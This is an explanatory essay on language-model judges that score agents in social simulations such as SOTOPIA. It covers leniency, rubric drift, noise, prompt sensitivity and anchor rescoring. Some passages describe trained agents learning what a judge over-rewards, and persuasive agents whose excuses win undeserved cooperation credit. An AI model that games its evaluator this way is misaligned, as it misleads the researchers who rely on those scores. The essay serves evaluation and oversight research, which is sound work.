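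The 3 for Ana's relationships is easy to defend because her speech brought the group together, and the strikers outside the gate do not know where she is when the transcript ends. But Emil was also at work that morning and may well have seen her at her bench. A judge that predicts the news will spread could give her −4, citing the same text. The rubric covers how the relationship changed "after the interaction" but does not specify whether that means the same morning or the following week.

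SOTOPIA has no dimension for keeping promises. A researcher using SOTOPIA-S4 could add one, scored from 0 to 10, and a judge might then give Ana 1 and Ben 10. Ana would then have a high score for relationships and a low one for keeping promises from the same transcript, and both would be reasonable. Without the extra dimension, her broken promise falls under social rules, which GPT-4 scored much too leniently.

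The mark for social rules also depends on how the judge classifies the situation. In the SocialGym episodes, the mark was almost always 0 because deception within a game did not count as a violation. If a judge classified the strike as a game of strategy, Ana's −5 would become 0 and her mean would rise to 3.7, well ahead of Ben's.

### What a judge can credit

The best argument for a model judge is that it can give credit for actions that the scenario's designers did not anticipate. In one SOTOPIA episode, a tired driver wants a friend to take over the wheel, but the friend wants to rest. The friend, played by GPT-4, suggests that they pull over and both get some sleep. This may be the most sensible solution. A judge that reads the conversation can give credit for it, but a payoff rule with entries only for "drives" and "refuses to drive" has no way to score it.

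A judge can also give credit for persuasion, which the payoff rule in the strike example leaves out. It could reward Ana for winning over the waverers while also penalising the lie. Suppose that Ana felt ashamed and, to make amends, shared her day's wage of 10 among the three strikers that evening. Her recorded fact would still be "worked" and her score would still be 22, unless the designer had tracked gifts. A judge could take the gift into account without any change to the rules.

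Misunderstandings are also difficult to count. *SocialVeil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took SOTOPIA scenarios and made one of the two characters vague, culturally indirect or overcome by emotion. It added two dimensions to the rubric, one for the confusion left at the end and one for how well the characters understood each other. When GPT-4o-mini talked to a vague partner, its score for goal completion fell by about a quarter, from 7.60 to 5.61. Mutual understanding fell much further, from 4.56 to 1.76 on a five-point scale. Scoring only goal completion would have hidden most of the damage to the conversation.

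On these two new dimensions, the judge's scores correlated at 0.80 and 0.79 with those of human raters, who scored 120 conversations. A model can evidently judge some aspects of conduct well, at least when the rubric describes them clearly. However, the sample deliberately mixed ordinary conversations with badly disrupted ones, and these two kinds are easier to tell apart than conversations of similar quality.

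People could do this reading themselves, but it takes time. Raters needed 10 to 15 minutes for a short SOTOPIA episode and about an hour per sample for the much longer stories in *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a simulation of literary worlds.

### One writer or separate agents

Even an accurate score for a story may be a poor measure of the agents in it, because the way the story was written can make success easier. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is this the real life?*, using SOTOPIA's characters and scenarios. In one condition, a single language model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation as a script. In another, two separate agents talked, each given only its own goal and whatever its character would know about the other. In the third, the agents were separate but could see each other's private information, and the researchers called them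 mind readers.

They ran 450 simulations for each model in each condition, and GPT-4 marked them all for goal completion.

| Who writes the conversation | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| One writer who knows everything | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Separate agents who can read minds | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Separate agents with private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |

The same judge scored the same model about 1.5 points higher in one case and 0.9 points higher in the other when the model wrote both parts. These models are now old, and the gap may well differ for current ones, but the reasons for it do not depend on the model being weak.

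One reason is that a single writer can see what both characters know. In one scenario, two strangers at a party each have a list of five friends and want to find out whether they have a friend in common. Only Jacob is on both lists. The single writer has one character ask about Jacob almost at once, while separate agents have to find him by asking questions. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the single writer's scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between separate agents. In this kind of scenario, the mind readers did about as well as the single writer.

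In bargaining, however, the mind readers did significantly worse than the single writer, even though they knew the other side's target price. A single writer also controls both people and can make them agree. Its scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents, which tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

If the buyer in a script gets the car at the price he wanted, he has achieved his goal in that story, and the judge's high mark is correct. But the mark does not show that the model can negotiate. A payoff rule would not solve this problem, because a rule that rewarded both sides for a sale would also have favoured the scripts. Closer reading is unlikely to help, since human readers found the scripts more natural than the conversations between separate agents.

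Agents trained on scripts can also pick up a scriptwriter's habits. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and then had it play single characters with private information. Its average goal-completion score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its share of completed sales rose from 30% to 93%. The researchers suspect it had learned to be agreeable rather than to bargain better. It barely improved at finding a mutual friend, a task where agreeing with the other person does not help.

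A reader therefore needs to know who wrote the characters' lines and what each writer knew, but published work does not always make this clear. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023, to find out how its conversations worked. They found that an early version used something close to a single scriptwriter. Concordia gives each character its own agent, but its game master can still narrate how people react. If a judge credits Ana with winning over Carla, it matters whether Carla's own agent decided to strike after hearing the speech or the game master wrote that the speech had convinced her.

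## Do language-model judges score too generously, and what does that do to cooperation rates?

When GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters in SOTOPIA, Zhou and colleagues found, it more often marked higher than lower. A judge that scores above a trusted reference on average is lenient, and its leniency is the mean gap between the two:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i - R_i)$$

Here $J_i$ and $R_i$ are the judge's and the reference's marks for episode $i$, and $n$ is the number of episodes. The reference can be a panel of careful human raters or, if the program stored what each agent did, the recorded outcome. $L$ is positive when the judge is lenient and negative when it is strict. $L$ depends on the reference, so a judge can look strict merely because the human raters were generous.

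A lenient judge does little harm to a comparison of agents within a scenario if it raises every score by the same amount. Suppose human raters give Ben 7 out of 10 for cooperativeness and Ana 5. A judge that adds one point to each gives them 8 and 6, and Ben still leads by two. The extra point does matter under a fixed standard such as "8 or more counts as cooperative", which Ben now meets.

Now suppose the judge gives higher marks for rousing speeches, adding four points for Ana and one for Ben. Ana's score rises from 5 to 9 and Ben's from 7 to 8, which puts Ana ahead. One agent's judged lead over another equals its true lead plus the difference in the judge's leniency towards the two. The judge's average leniency over all agents is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking is right. Researchers have to measure leniency separately for agents that behave differently.

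### Agents trained on a judge's marks

The best evidence of this kind from a social simulation comes from *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to play SOTOPIA's characters better. GPT-4 wrote new scenarios, agents acted them out, and GPT-4 scored each character for goal completion. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on the highest-scoring conversations, using those between two GPT-4 agents for behaviour cloning and the model's own for self-reinforcement. Behaviour cloning followed by self-reinforcement produced the best agent.

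The test used 14 hard scenarios, with GPT-3.5 always playing the other character. GPT-4 and human raters each scored 28 performances per agent on goal completion, and the raters did not know which character the tested model was playing.

| Agent | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 2.89 | 3.25 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.32 | 3.96 | 0.64 |
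| Behaviour cloning only | 3.55 | 4.82 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 4.29 | 5.71 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.08 | 4.21 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.25 | 5.89 | 0.64 |

The full training raised the judge's scores by 2.46 points but human scores by only 1.40, so more than two-fifths of the apparent improvement was extra leniency by the judge.

The gap between the judge's scores and people's also varied enough between agents to change their order. People scored GPT-3.5 above the cloned agent, but the judge ranked them the other way round. People also scored GPT-4 nearly a point above the best trained agent, while the judge scored the two almost equally. With only 28 performances per agent, chance could explain some of these differences, and even the difference of nearly a point in human scores was not statistically significant.

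Wang, Yu and colleagues link the growing gap to the training target. An agent trained on the conversations a judge scores highest learns whatever the judge over-rewards, along with any real skill. The cloned agents had also learned to talk like GPT-4, the judge, which may matter too. Self-reinforcement alone raised the gap much less than cloning did. But GPT-4's own gap was only 0.64, so similarity to the judge can't be the whole explanation.

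The agent may also have learned to reach agreements on terms that suited the other side, and the judge may have given too much credit for a friendly ending. Human raters gave GPT-3.5, the partner, 2.98 for its own goals against the untrained model and 5.55 against the best trained one, so training helped the partner more than the agent. The study did not test this explanation.

On believability, by contrast, the judge missed about half of the improvement that people saw after training. It gave the untrained agent 8.25 while people gave it 5.25, and training reduced this three-point gap to 1.91. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the average over all seven dimensions, which rose by 0.92 according to the judge and 0.91 according to people. Anyone who checked only this overall score would have found a steady leniency of about 0.85 points and wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

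Later agents show a similar gap. *Sotopia-RL* used GPT-4o to judge three trained agents, which received 6.84, 7.21 and 7.81 for goal completion. People gave the same agents 5.41, 5.80 and 5.89. The order is the same, but the judge put the best agent 0.60 ahead of the second, while people had it only 0.09 ahead. (The two sets of marks may not cover the same episodes, so the exact gaps are uncertain.)

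The judge's scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.87, for the agent with the largest gap between the two. Both can be true because adding the same bonus to every episode's score doesn't change the correlation.

Using several judges is a common check. *Sotopia-RL* used five models to score its agents, and all five preferred the agent trained by the full method. The paper takes this as evidence that training had not merely exploited one judge. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) reports a similar result with three judges, which gave different absolute scores but agreed on which of two training methods was better. Such agreement makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation for the results, but the judges could all be too lenient. The second paper acknowledges that nobody had validated its two additional judges against human ratings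 in SOTOPIA.

Long transcripts may make leniency worse. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA*, the same two characters go through a chain of 40 episodes. The researchers read the results and found that GPT-4 overrated believability, mostly late in the chain. They then gave it a checklist of eight failures, such as repeating a sentence or chatting on after both characters had reached their goals, and deducted five points for each failure it found. In a manual check, 78% to 90% of the checklist verdicts were right, depending on the item.

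### Lenient judges in other fields

Simulations offer little more evidence than this, so the rest of this part draws on studies from other fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually make it crash. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, but a human expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, and the judge praised this as defensive.

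These are selected cases, so an average gap can't be calculated from them. A fault in an early prototype provides better evidence of a general tendency. The software recorded a 3 for every item, and the average distance from the reference marks fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the judge had been giving so many 4s and 5s that a constant 3 was closer. This evidence is also limited, because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code collections in the benchmark and a model tuned to match their scores marked the rest.

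According to Wahi, this happens because tidy names and helpful comments are visible on the page, while a reader can find the defect only by working out what the code will do when it runs. Ana's case is similar. Her speech takes up a page of transcript, but a reader sees the harm done by her walk through the side gate only by connecting it with her promise.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language-model judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that accepts nearly everything will be accurate on valid feedback, so that accuracy alone is not evidence of skill.

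Language models rate conversations between people and robots too positively on some questions but not on others. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), five models rated 25 conversations between older adults and a robot. The models answered as the robot in the conversation, not as an outside judge. On five-point scales, people's ratings of their own experience averaged 3.29 for satisfaction, 3.20 for interest and 3.00 for comfort, and all five models gave higher averages on all three. No model's average for enjoyment was higher than the people's 4.00.

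Some of the newer models did better on interest, which GPT-3.5 overrated by 1.16 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.21. The models' comfort ratings correlated negatively with people's own, between −0.44 and −0.67, so the models tended to rate people as more comfortable when those people had found the conversation stranger. Lockwood and colleagues think the models treated engagement as a sign of comfort. The leniency therefore varies with behaviour and is greatest for someone who talks a lot while feeling uneasy.

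### Judges that are stricter than people

Other studies, again from outside social simulation, found the opposite. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, had GPT-5-mini write 30 reports on racial disparities in Californian prison sentences. The same model and people with training in statistics then judged the reports using the same rubric, with marks from 0 to 1. The model's overall average was 0.71 and the human average 0.76.

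The model was stricter than the human evaluators on seven of the nine items, equal on one, and more generous only on how well the reports explained p-values, a measure of statistical significance. The largest difference was on the limitations of the data, which the model scored 0.75 and people scored 0.94. This is surprising because judges often favour text written by the same model, and here the judge was marking its own work. But Komarla suggests that the human evaluators may have been generous on that item, which would partly explain why the model seemed strict.

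In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language-model judge marked a model's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers, while two of the researchers, who had the official answers and the relevant legal texts, accepted 72.0%. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but left out details, and a human rater would have accepted them.

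### When leniency appears

Leniency varies from one model judge to another, which is one reason the results differ. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, gave several judges the same task. Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse.

How lenient a judge is probably also depends on its task. In several of the lenient cases, the judge had to form an overall impression of fluent, well-presented material with a hidden fault. In the strict cases, it mostly compared a document with a list of required contents, and omissions are easy to penalize. This explanation fits most of the studies, but none of them tested it. When Wahi added rules that capped the mark for particular known defects, agreement with the reference did not improve, which is evidence against the explanation.

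Of the conditions under which language-model judges score too generously, training agents on the judge's own scores has the most direct support from social simulation. A researcher who uses the same model to train and evaluate agents should expect inflated results.

A question about cooperation can easily resemble the lenient cases. A judge deciding whether Ana cooperated reads a promise, a stirring speech and grateful replies before the one sentence in which she clocks in. Asking only whether she went to work is closer to using a checklist and leaves less room for the speech to affect the answer.

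### How the judge's errors enter a cooperation rate

Suppose an agent plays many episodes and a judge decides, for each one, whether the agent cooperated. Three quantities determine the cooperation rate that the judge will report:

- $p$ is the true rate, the share of episodes in which the agent really cooperated.
- $s$ is the judge's sensitivity, the share of cooperative episodes that it records as cooperative.
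- $c$ is its specificity, the share of uncooperative episodes that it records as uncooperative.

The expected reported rate $q$ is

$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term is deserved credit, from the share $p$ of episodes in which the agent cooperates. The judge records cooperation in a share $s$ of those. The second term is undeserved credit, from the share $1-p$ in which the agent fails to cooperate. The judge still records cooperation in a share $1-c$ of those. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for the share of answers that a judge marks as correct.

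In the legal study, the judge accepted 61.2 of every 72.0 correct answers, so $s$ is 0.85, and rejected 27.1 of every 28.0 incorrect ones, so $c$ is about 0.97. With $p$ at 0.72, the formula's first term is 0.612 and its second is 0.009, which add up to the judge's reported 62.1%.

Subtracting the true rate from the reported one gives the leniency of the rate:

$$q - p = (1-c)(1-p) - (1-s)p$$

Undeserved credit pushes the reported rate up and missed cooperation pulls it down. The two cancel when

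$$p = \frac{1-c}{(1-c)+(1-s)}$$

The judge overstates cooperation below this value and understates it above. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.7$, whose balance point is 0.75. With the same error rates, this judge would be lenient towards a group that cooperates half the time and strict towards one that cooperates 90% of the time.

For the legal judge, the balance point is about 0.18, so the judge understates any true rate above 18%. For a judge of student feedback with $s$ = 0.96 and $c$ = 0.25, at the edge of the published limits, the balance point is 0.95, so that judge would overstate almost any cooperation rate found in practice.

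It would also hide real differences. Rearranging the formula gives

$$q = (1-c) + (s+c-1)p$$

so the judge multiplies every difference between true rates by $s+c-1$, which is 0.21 in this case. Suppose one version of a simulated society cooperates in 20% of episodes and another in 60%. The judge would report about 79% and 88%. A researcher might conclude that both societies are highly cooperative and that whatever distinguishes them hardly matters.

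### How the less cooperative agent can take the lead

If $s$ and $c$ are the same for every agent and $s+c$ is greater than 1, the agent with the higher true rate also has the higher expected reported rate. The order can change if the error rates differ between agents.

In this invented case, agents A and B each play 200 episodes. A speaks plainly, while B makes warm promises, praises the group, and has a good explanation ready whenever it fails to cooperate. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 for both agents, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and only 0.60 for B, because B's explanations often persuade the judge.

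| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the agent cooperated | 120 | 100 |
| Of these, recorded as cooperation | 114 | 95 |
| Episodes in which the agent did not cooperate | 80 | 100 |
| Of these, recorded as cooperation | 8 | 40 |
| True cooperation rate | 60% | 50% |
| Reported cooperation rate | 61% | 67.5% |

A's reported rate is almost exactly right, but B's is 17.5 percentage points too high, so B appears to lead by 6.5 points despite being the less cooperative agent. Even 28 mistaken credits, rather than 40, would be enough to put B ahead, which is a false-credit rate of 28%, against 10% for A.

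A judge whose accuracy varies between agents can distort the ranking here more than one that is less accurate for every agent. If specificity were 0.60 for A as well, A's reported rate would be 73% and it would still lead, but by 5.5 points instead of 10. Making the judge better at detecting uncooperative behavior by plain speakers, but not by persuasive ones, can therefore turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

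An ordinary accuracy check might not reveal that most of the judge's errors favour one side. The judge is right in 93% of A's episodes and 77.5% of B's, or about 85% overall. The strict legal judge agreed with people only slightly more often, at 88.3%. Researchers who estimate $s$ and $c$ separately for each agent can solve the formula for the true rates.

High agreement with human raters does not always prevent false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often biased judges lead researchers to report a difference between two equally good systems. For ratings on a scale, under most measures of agreement, the rate of these false findings was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to its normal level only above 0.99. A consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one system can look like a clear result.

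None of this applies when code counts the rate from choices on a fixed list. If Ana has to pick STRIKE or WORK, the program records her choice directly, so $s$ and $c$ are both 1. But if the game master describes her morning in prose and a language model extracts "struck" or "worked" from it, that model has its own $s$ and $c$, and the formula applies to the extraction even if a fixed payoff rule computes everything that follows.

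## Does a language-model judge hold to the same standard throughout?

Suppose a team runs the strike simulation in March, then again in June with redesigned agents. A model judge rates each worker's cooperativeness out of ten, and the average rises from 6.1 to 6.8. If the judge's ratings are too high by the same amount in both months, the difference between the averages is unaffected. But if the judge rates the same behavior higher in June than in March, some or all of the rise comes from the judge.

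Rubric drift is a change in the standard a judge applies when the intended standard has not changed. To distinguish drift from other causes of changing scores, the team can have the judge rescore a transcript it scored in March several times in June and see whether the average score has changed.

| What differs between March and June | Does the average score of an old transcript move? | What to call it |
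|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the team only calls the judge again | No | Noise |
| The prompt | It can | Drift |
| The scenarios | No | Uneven standard |
| The length of the transcripts | No | Uneven standard |
| The judge model | It can | Drift |

Only changes to the prompt or the model cause drift in this strict sense. Noise moves individual scores in both directions without bias, so averaging reduces it. New scenarios or longer transcripts don't change how the judge scores old transcripts. But the judge may score some kinds of transcript more generously than others, and the average then rises if June's episodes include more of those kinds.

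### When people revise the standard

"Criteria drift" refers to people changing their grading criteria as they see more outputs, not to inconsistency in a language-model judge. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues had nine programmers grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entries were proper nouns.

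Here the intended standard changed. A team that reads the strike transcripts might likewise decide that a promise made under threat should not count. A judge that still applies the old rubric is then out of date, although it has not drifted. The team should rewrite the rubric and rescore everything. With rubric drift, the rubric may be fine and the team should correct the judge instead. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they happen to see.

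### The same question asked twice

Most measurements of noise come from outside social simulation. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings, and measured each judge's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the judges checked summaries for factual errors, agreement ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When the judges compared two chatbots' conversations, agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

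Newer judges are more consistent when they judge the same answers again, at least with the temperature set to 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges at that setting, including several released in early 2026. Average agreement between repeats was 0.94 on a standard set of chatbot answers and 0.91 on a harder set.

A judge's consistency also depends on the criterion. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), judges repeatedly scored transcripts of software agents at work. Agreement was 0.93 on whether the agent worked efficiently, but lower on the quality of its plan and the consistency of its logic. A judge would probably be more consistent in scoring whether Ana went to work than whether she was considerate.

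How much noise matters depends on how the scores are used. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers received different scores in different rounds, but no model's average moved by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a judge to choose the best of eight attempts at transcribing a table. Across three rounds of scoring, the judge gave the top score to the same attempt or attempts for only 16 of 39 tables.

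In the strike example, suppose the score of a single transcript typically varies by one point between calls. Over 100 transcripts, the average varies by $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$ points, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.14. Judge noise is therefore unlikely to explain a rise of 0.7, but it could easily explain a lead of 0.1 in a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, rescored 200 items ten times and found that the uncertainty from judging was about as large as the usual gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

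Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts when asked again, at 0.99, but it also favoured one of the two answer positions in the prompt. That position won about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both. Asking again doesn't remove such an error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes from repeated calls to one small judge. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the votes mostly shared the same mistakes.

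### A reworded prompt

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of prompt changes, grew out of a problem at the Chinese company Ant Group, where a team was using a judge to score a financial assistant. When the team added one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted. The study then tested three parts of the prompt that should either make no difference to the standard or only clarify it.

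Five models scored chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The baseline prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5, used Arabic numerals and gave no reference answer. One set of changes reversed or shuffled the descriptions. Another replaced the numerals with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. The third added a reference answer labelled with its score, as an example for the judge.

This table covers the largest of the four datasets, which has 2,780 answers. Each cell gives the percentage of scores that changed from the baseline, followed by the average size of the change in points, counting unchanged scores as 0.

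| Judge | Order 5 to 1 | Shuffled order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% (0.29) | 23% (0.27) | 18% (0.21) | 17% (0.19) | 46% (0.56) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% (0.29) | 31% (0.36) | 20% (0.23) | 20% (0.23) | 39% (0.49) |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% (0.33) | 26% (0.30) | 25% (0.28) | 29% (0.33) | 38% (0.77) |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% (0.53) | 35% (0.40) | 31% (0.35) | 33% (0.38) | 36% (0.44) |
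| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% (0.34) | 28% (0.31) | 25% (0.27) | 22% (0.23) | 35% (0.41) |

Listing the same descriptions in reverse order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores. Results on the other datasets were broadly similar. The most extreme figure was 52%, when Qwen3-32B used Roman numerals on one of the small datasets.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the prompt. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not report how often scores changed when the prompt stayed the same, and the judges that Norman and colleagues tested at that setting still sometimes gave different judgments when a prompt was repeated. Scores also moved in both directions, and for every judge except Qwen3-8B, changes to the order and the labels left the overall distribution of scores largely unchanged. Such prompt edits may therefore do more harm to individual scores and close rankings than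 to an average cooperation score.

Some prompt formats also improved the judges' scoring, though no single format suited every judge. Descending order raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on the largest dataset from 0.57 to 0.58 and Mistral-Small's from 0.51 to 0.54. Letters helped DeepSeek-V3 on all four datasets. Roman numerals helped GPT-4o slightly but made Qwen3-8B worse. Li and colleagues advise against a shuffled order because it usually reduced accuracy, but it improved GPT-4o's accuracy on three of the four datasets. Most of these differences are small, so a team should test a format on its own judge before adopting it.

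The clearest remedy was a reference answer worth full marks, which gave the best or nearly the best agreement with people on both datasets that had one. References worth 1 to 4 were riskier, because several judges then gave other answers a similar score. For the strike, the equivalent would be a transcript in which a worker keeps every promise and bears a fair share of the cost. Nobody seems to have tested this in a simulation, where there may be many ways to earn full marks. The full-mark reference also changed scores more than most of the other remedies did, so a team should add it before the first episode. Adding it between March and June would improve the judge but make the scores from those two months hard to compare.

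### Harder scenarios and longer stories

A judge can agree well with people on one set of cases and poorly on the next, even when its model and prompt stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement "judge drift", which is a broader meaning of "drift" than the one used here.

The evidence from social simulation comes from a comparison in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*. Three judges scored goal completion for agents trained with the paper's own method, AMPO, and with an established one, GRPO. They did this for the full set of SOTOPIA scenarios and for the hard ones alone.

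| Judge | All scenarios: GRPO | All scenarios: AMPO | Hard scenarios: GRPO | Hard scenarios: AMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.87 | 8.95 | 7.44 | 7.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.55 | 8.64 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.97 | 9.08 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

All three judges put AMPO ahead on both sets, and so did human annotators who compared the methods directly. Such agreement is fairly easy to reach because two methods can be ranked in only two ways, and it doesn't show that the judges would agree on a ranking of ten agents.

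It also doesn't make their scores interchangeable. On the hard scenarios, Llama gave GRPO, the weaker method, 8.44, and GPT-4o gave the better method 7.85. A reader who found these scores in separate papers would wrongly conclude that GRPO was ahead by more than half a point.

Subtracting a constant from Llama's scores would not solve the problem either. Llama's scores were about 0.1 points higher than GPT-4o's on the full set, but between 0.7 and 1.0 points higher on the hard scenarios. AMPO's lead on the hard scenarios was also smaller, at 0.14 under Llama compared with 0.41 under GPT-4o. The paper attributes this to Llama being a weaker model that is less able to tell good performances from poor ones. If June's strike scenarios were harder than March's, the same agents' average score would fall much less under a judge like Llama than under one like GPT-4o.

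There is less evidence about the effect of length. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA*, GPT-4 was lenient late in the chains, which could have hidden a slow decline in the agents' believability. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were less consistent on conversations than on summaries, but the questions also differed between the two tasks. A proper test would compare scores for the same conduct in a short transcript and a long one, but no such test seems to have been published.

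### A new model behind the same rubric

Developers often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, and many expect the newer one to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. Forty-eight proposals were anchors, a fixed set chosen to include both sound and flawed work. Most judges also scored a larger pool. The shifts below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

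| Change of judge | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | not measured |

Three of the five new judges were more lenient, so newer judges are not reliably stricter. Two worse problems are not visible in the average shift. Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction can convert the old scores into the new ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, yet it wrote a different and relevant assessment of each proposal, so a researcher who read only the explanations would not have noticed the problem.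 Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, and Mistral-Small 3.2 did not have this problem when judging computer code.

Some of the reshuffling is noise, which Zhang and Yang measured by running the same version of the judge twice. Replacing the judge changed the membership of the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rerunning the same judge did. Replacing the judge halfway through a contest could therefore change who qualifies.

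A team may not know that its judge has changed. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested one of its judges under a name ending in "latest" and did not record which version answered in the main runs. A separate check that day logged the same version for all 2,250 requests, so the judge probably did not change during the main runs. A study lasting from March to June could not rely on a one-day check.

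### Rescoring anchor transcripts

Researchers can check for changes in the judge by keeping a set of old transcripts and having the current judge rescore them at intervals. The agents' behavior in these anchor transcripts is fixed, so if the average score moves by more than noise can explain, the judge has changed.

In the strike example, the team set aside 40 transcripts in March. The judge gave them an average of 5.8 then and gives them 6.3 in June. Let $\bar{J}$ be the average score of each month's new episodes and $\bar{A}$ the average score of the anchors. The estimated change in the agents is

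$$(\bar{J}_{\text{June}} - \bar{J}_{\text{March}}) - (\bar{A}_{\text{June}} - \bar{A}_{\text{March}}) = (6.8 - 6.1) - (6.3 - 5.8) = 0.2$$

So 0.5 of the apparent rise of 0.7 comes from the judge, and the remaining 0.2 is uncertain. Suppose the changes in the 40 anchor scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of their mean is then $0.8/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.13, and a 95% interval for the judge's shift runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. The agents' improvement could therefore be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.45, before counting the variation between episodes.

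The team also has to check whether the anchors have changed order. Suppose four of them scored 7, 6, 4.5 and 3 in March. If all four later rise by 0.5, the order is unchanged and subtracting 0.5 corrects the scores. But the mean also rises by 0.5 if only the third anchor changes, from 4.5 to 6.5, which puts it above the second. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would then leave the third 1.5 points too high and the other three half a point too low. To track such changes, the team can count the pairs of anchors that have swapped places, here one of six, and compare that with the number that swap when the same judge scores the anchors twice on the same day.

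Zhang and Yang recommend a different action for each result. If most anchors now get the same score, or the judge barely separates good anchors from bad, the team should not use that judge. If the order of the anchors has changed by more than repeated scoring would explain, the team should rescore everything with one judge or go back to the old one. A correction is enough only if the order has held and the average has moved. Their check took about 200 calls, and they suggest using at least 24 varied anchors.

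Detecting small shifts requires more anchors than that. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a service that mixes one anchor into every five ordinary items, then replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The replacement raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, mixed in a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Telling the original judge to keep the top mark for flawless work changed scores more than replacing it did, lowering some by as much as 0.23.

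Li also shows why a team should not run an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score and stop at the first alarm. On one dataset, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A team can avoid this problem by scheduling its checks in advance and correcting for how many there are, or by using a test designed for continuous monitoring, as Li does.

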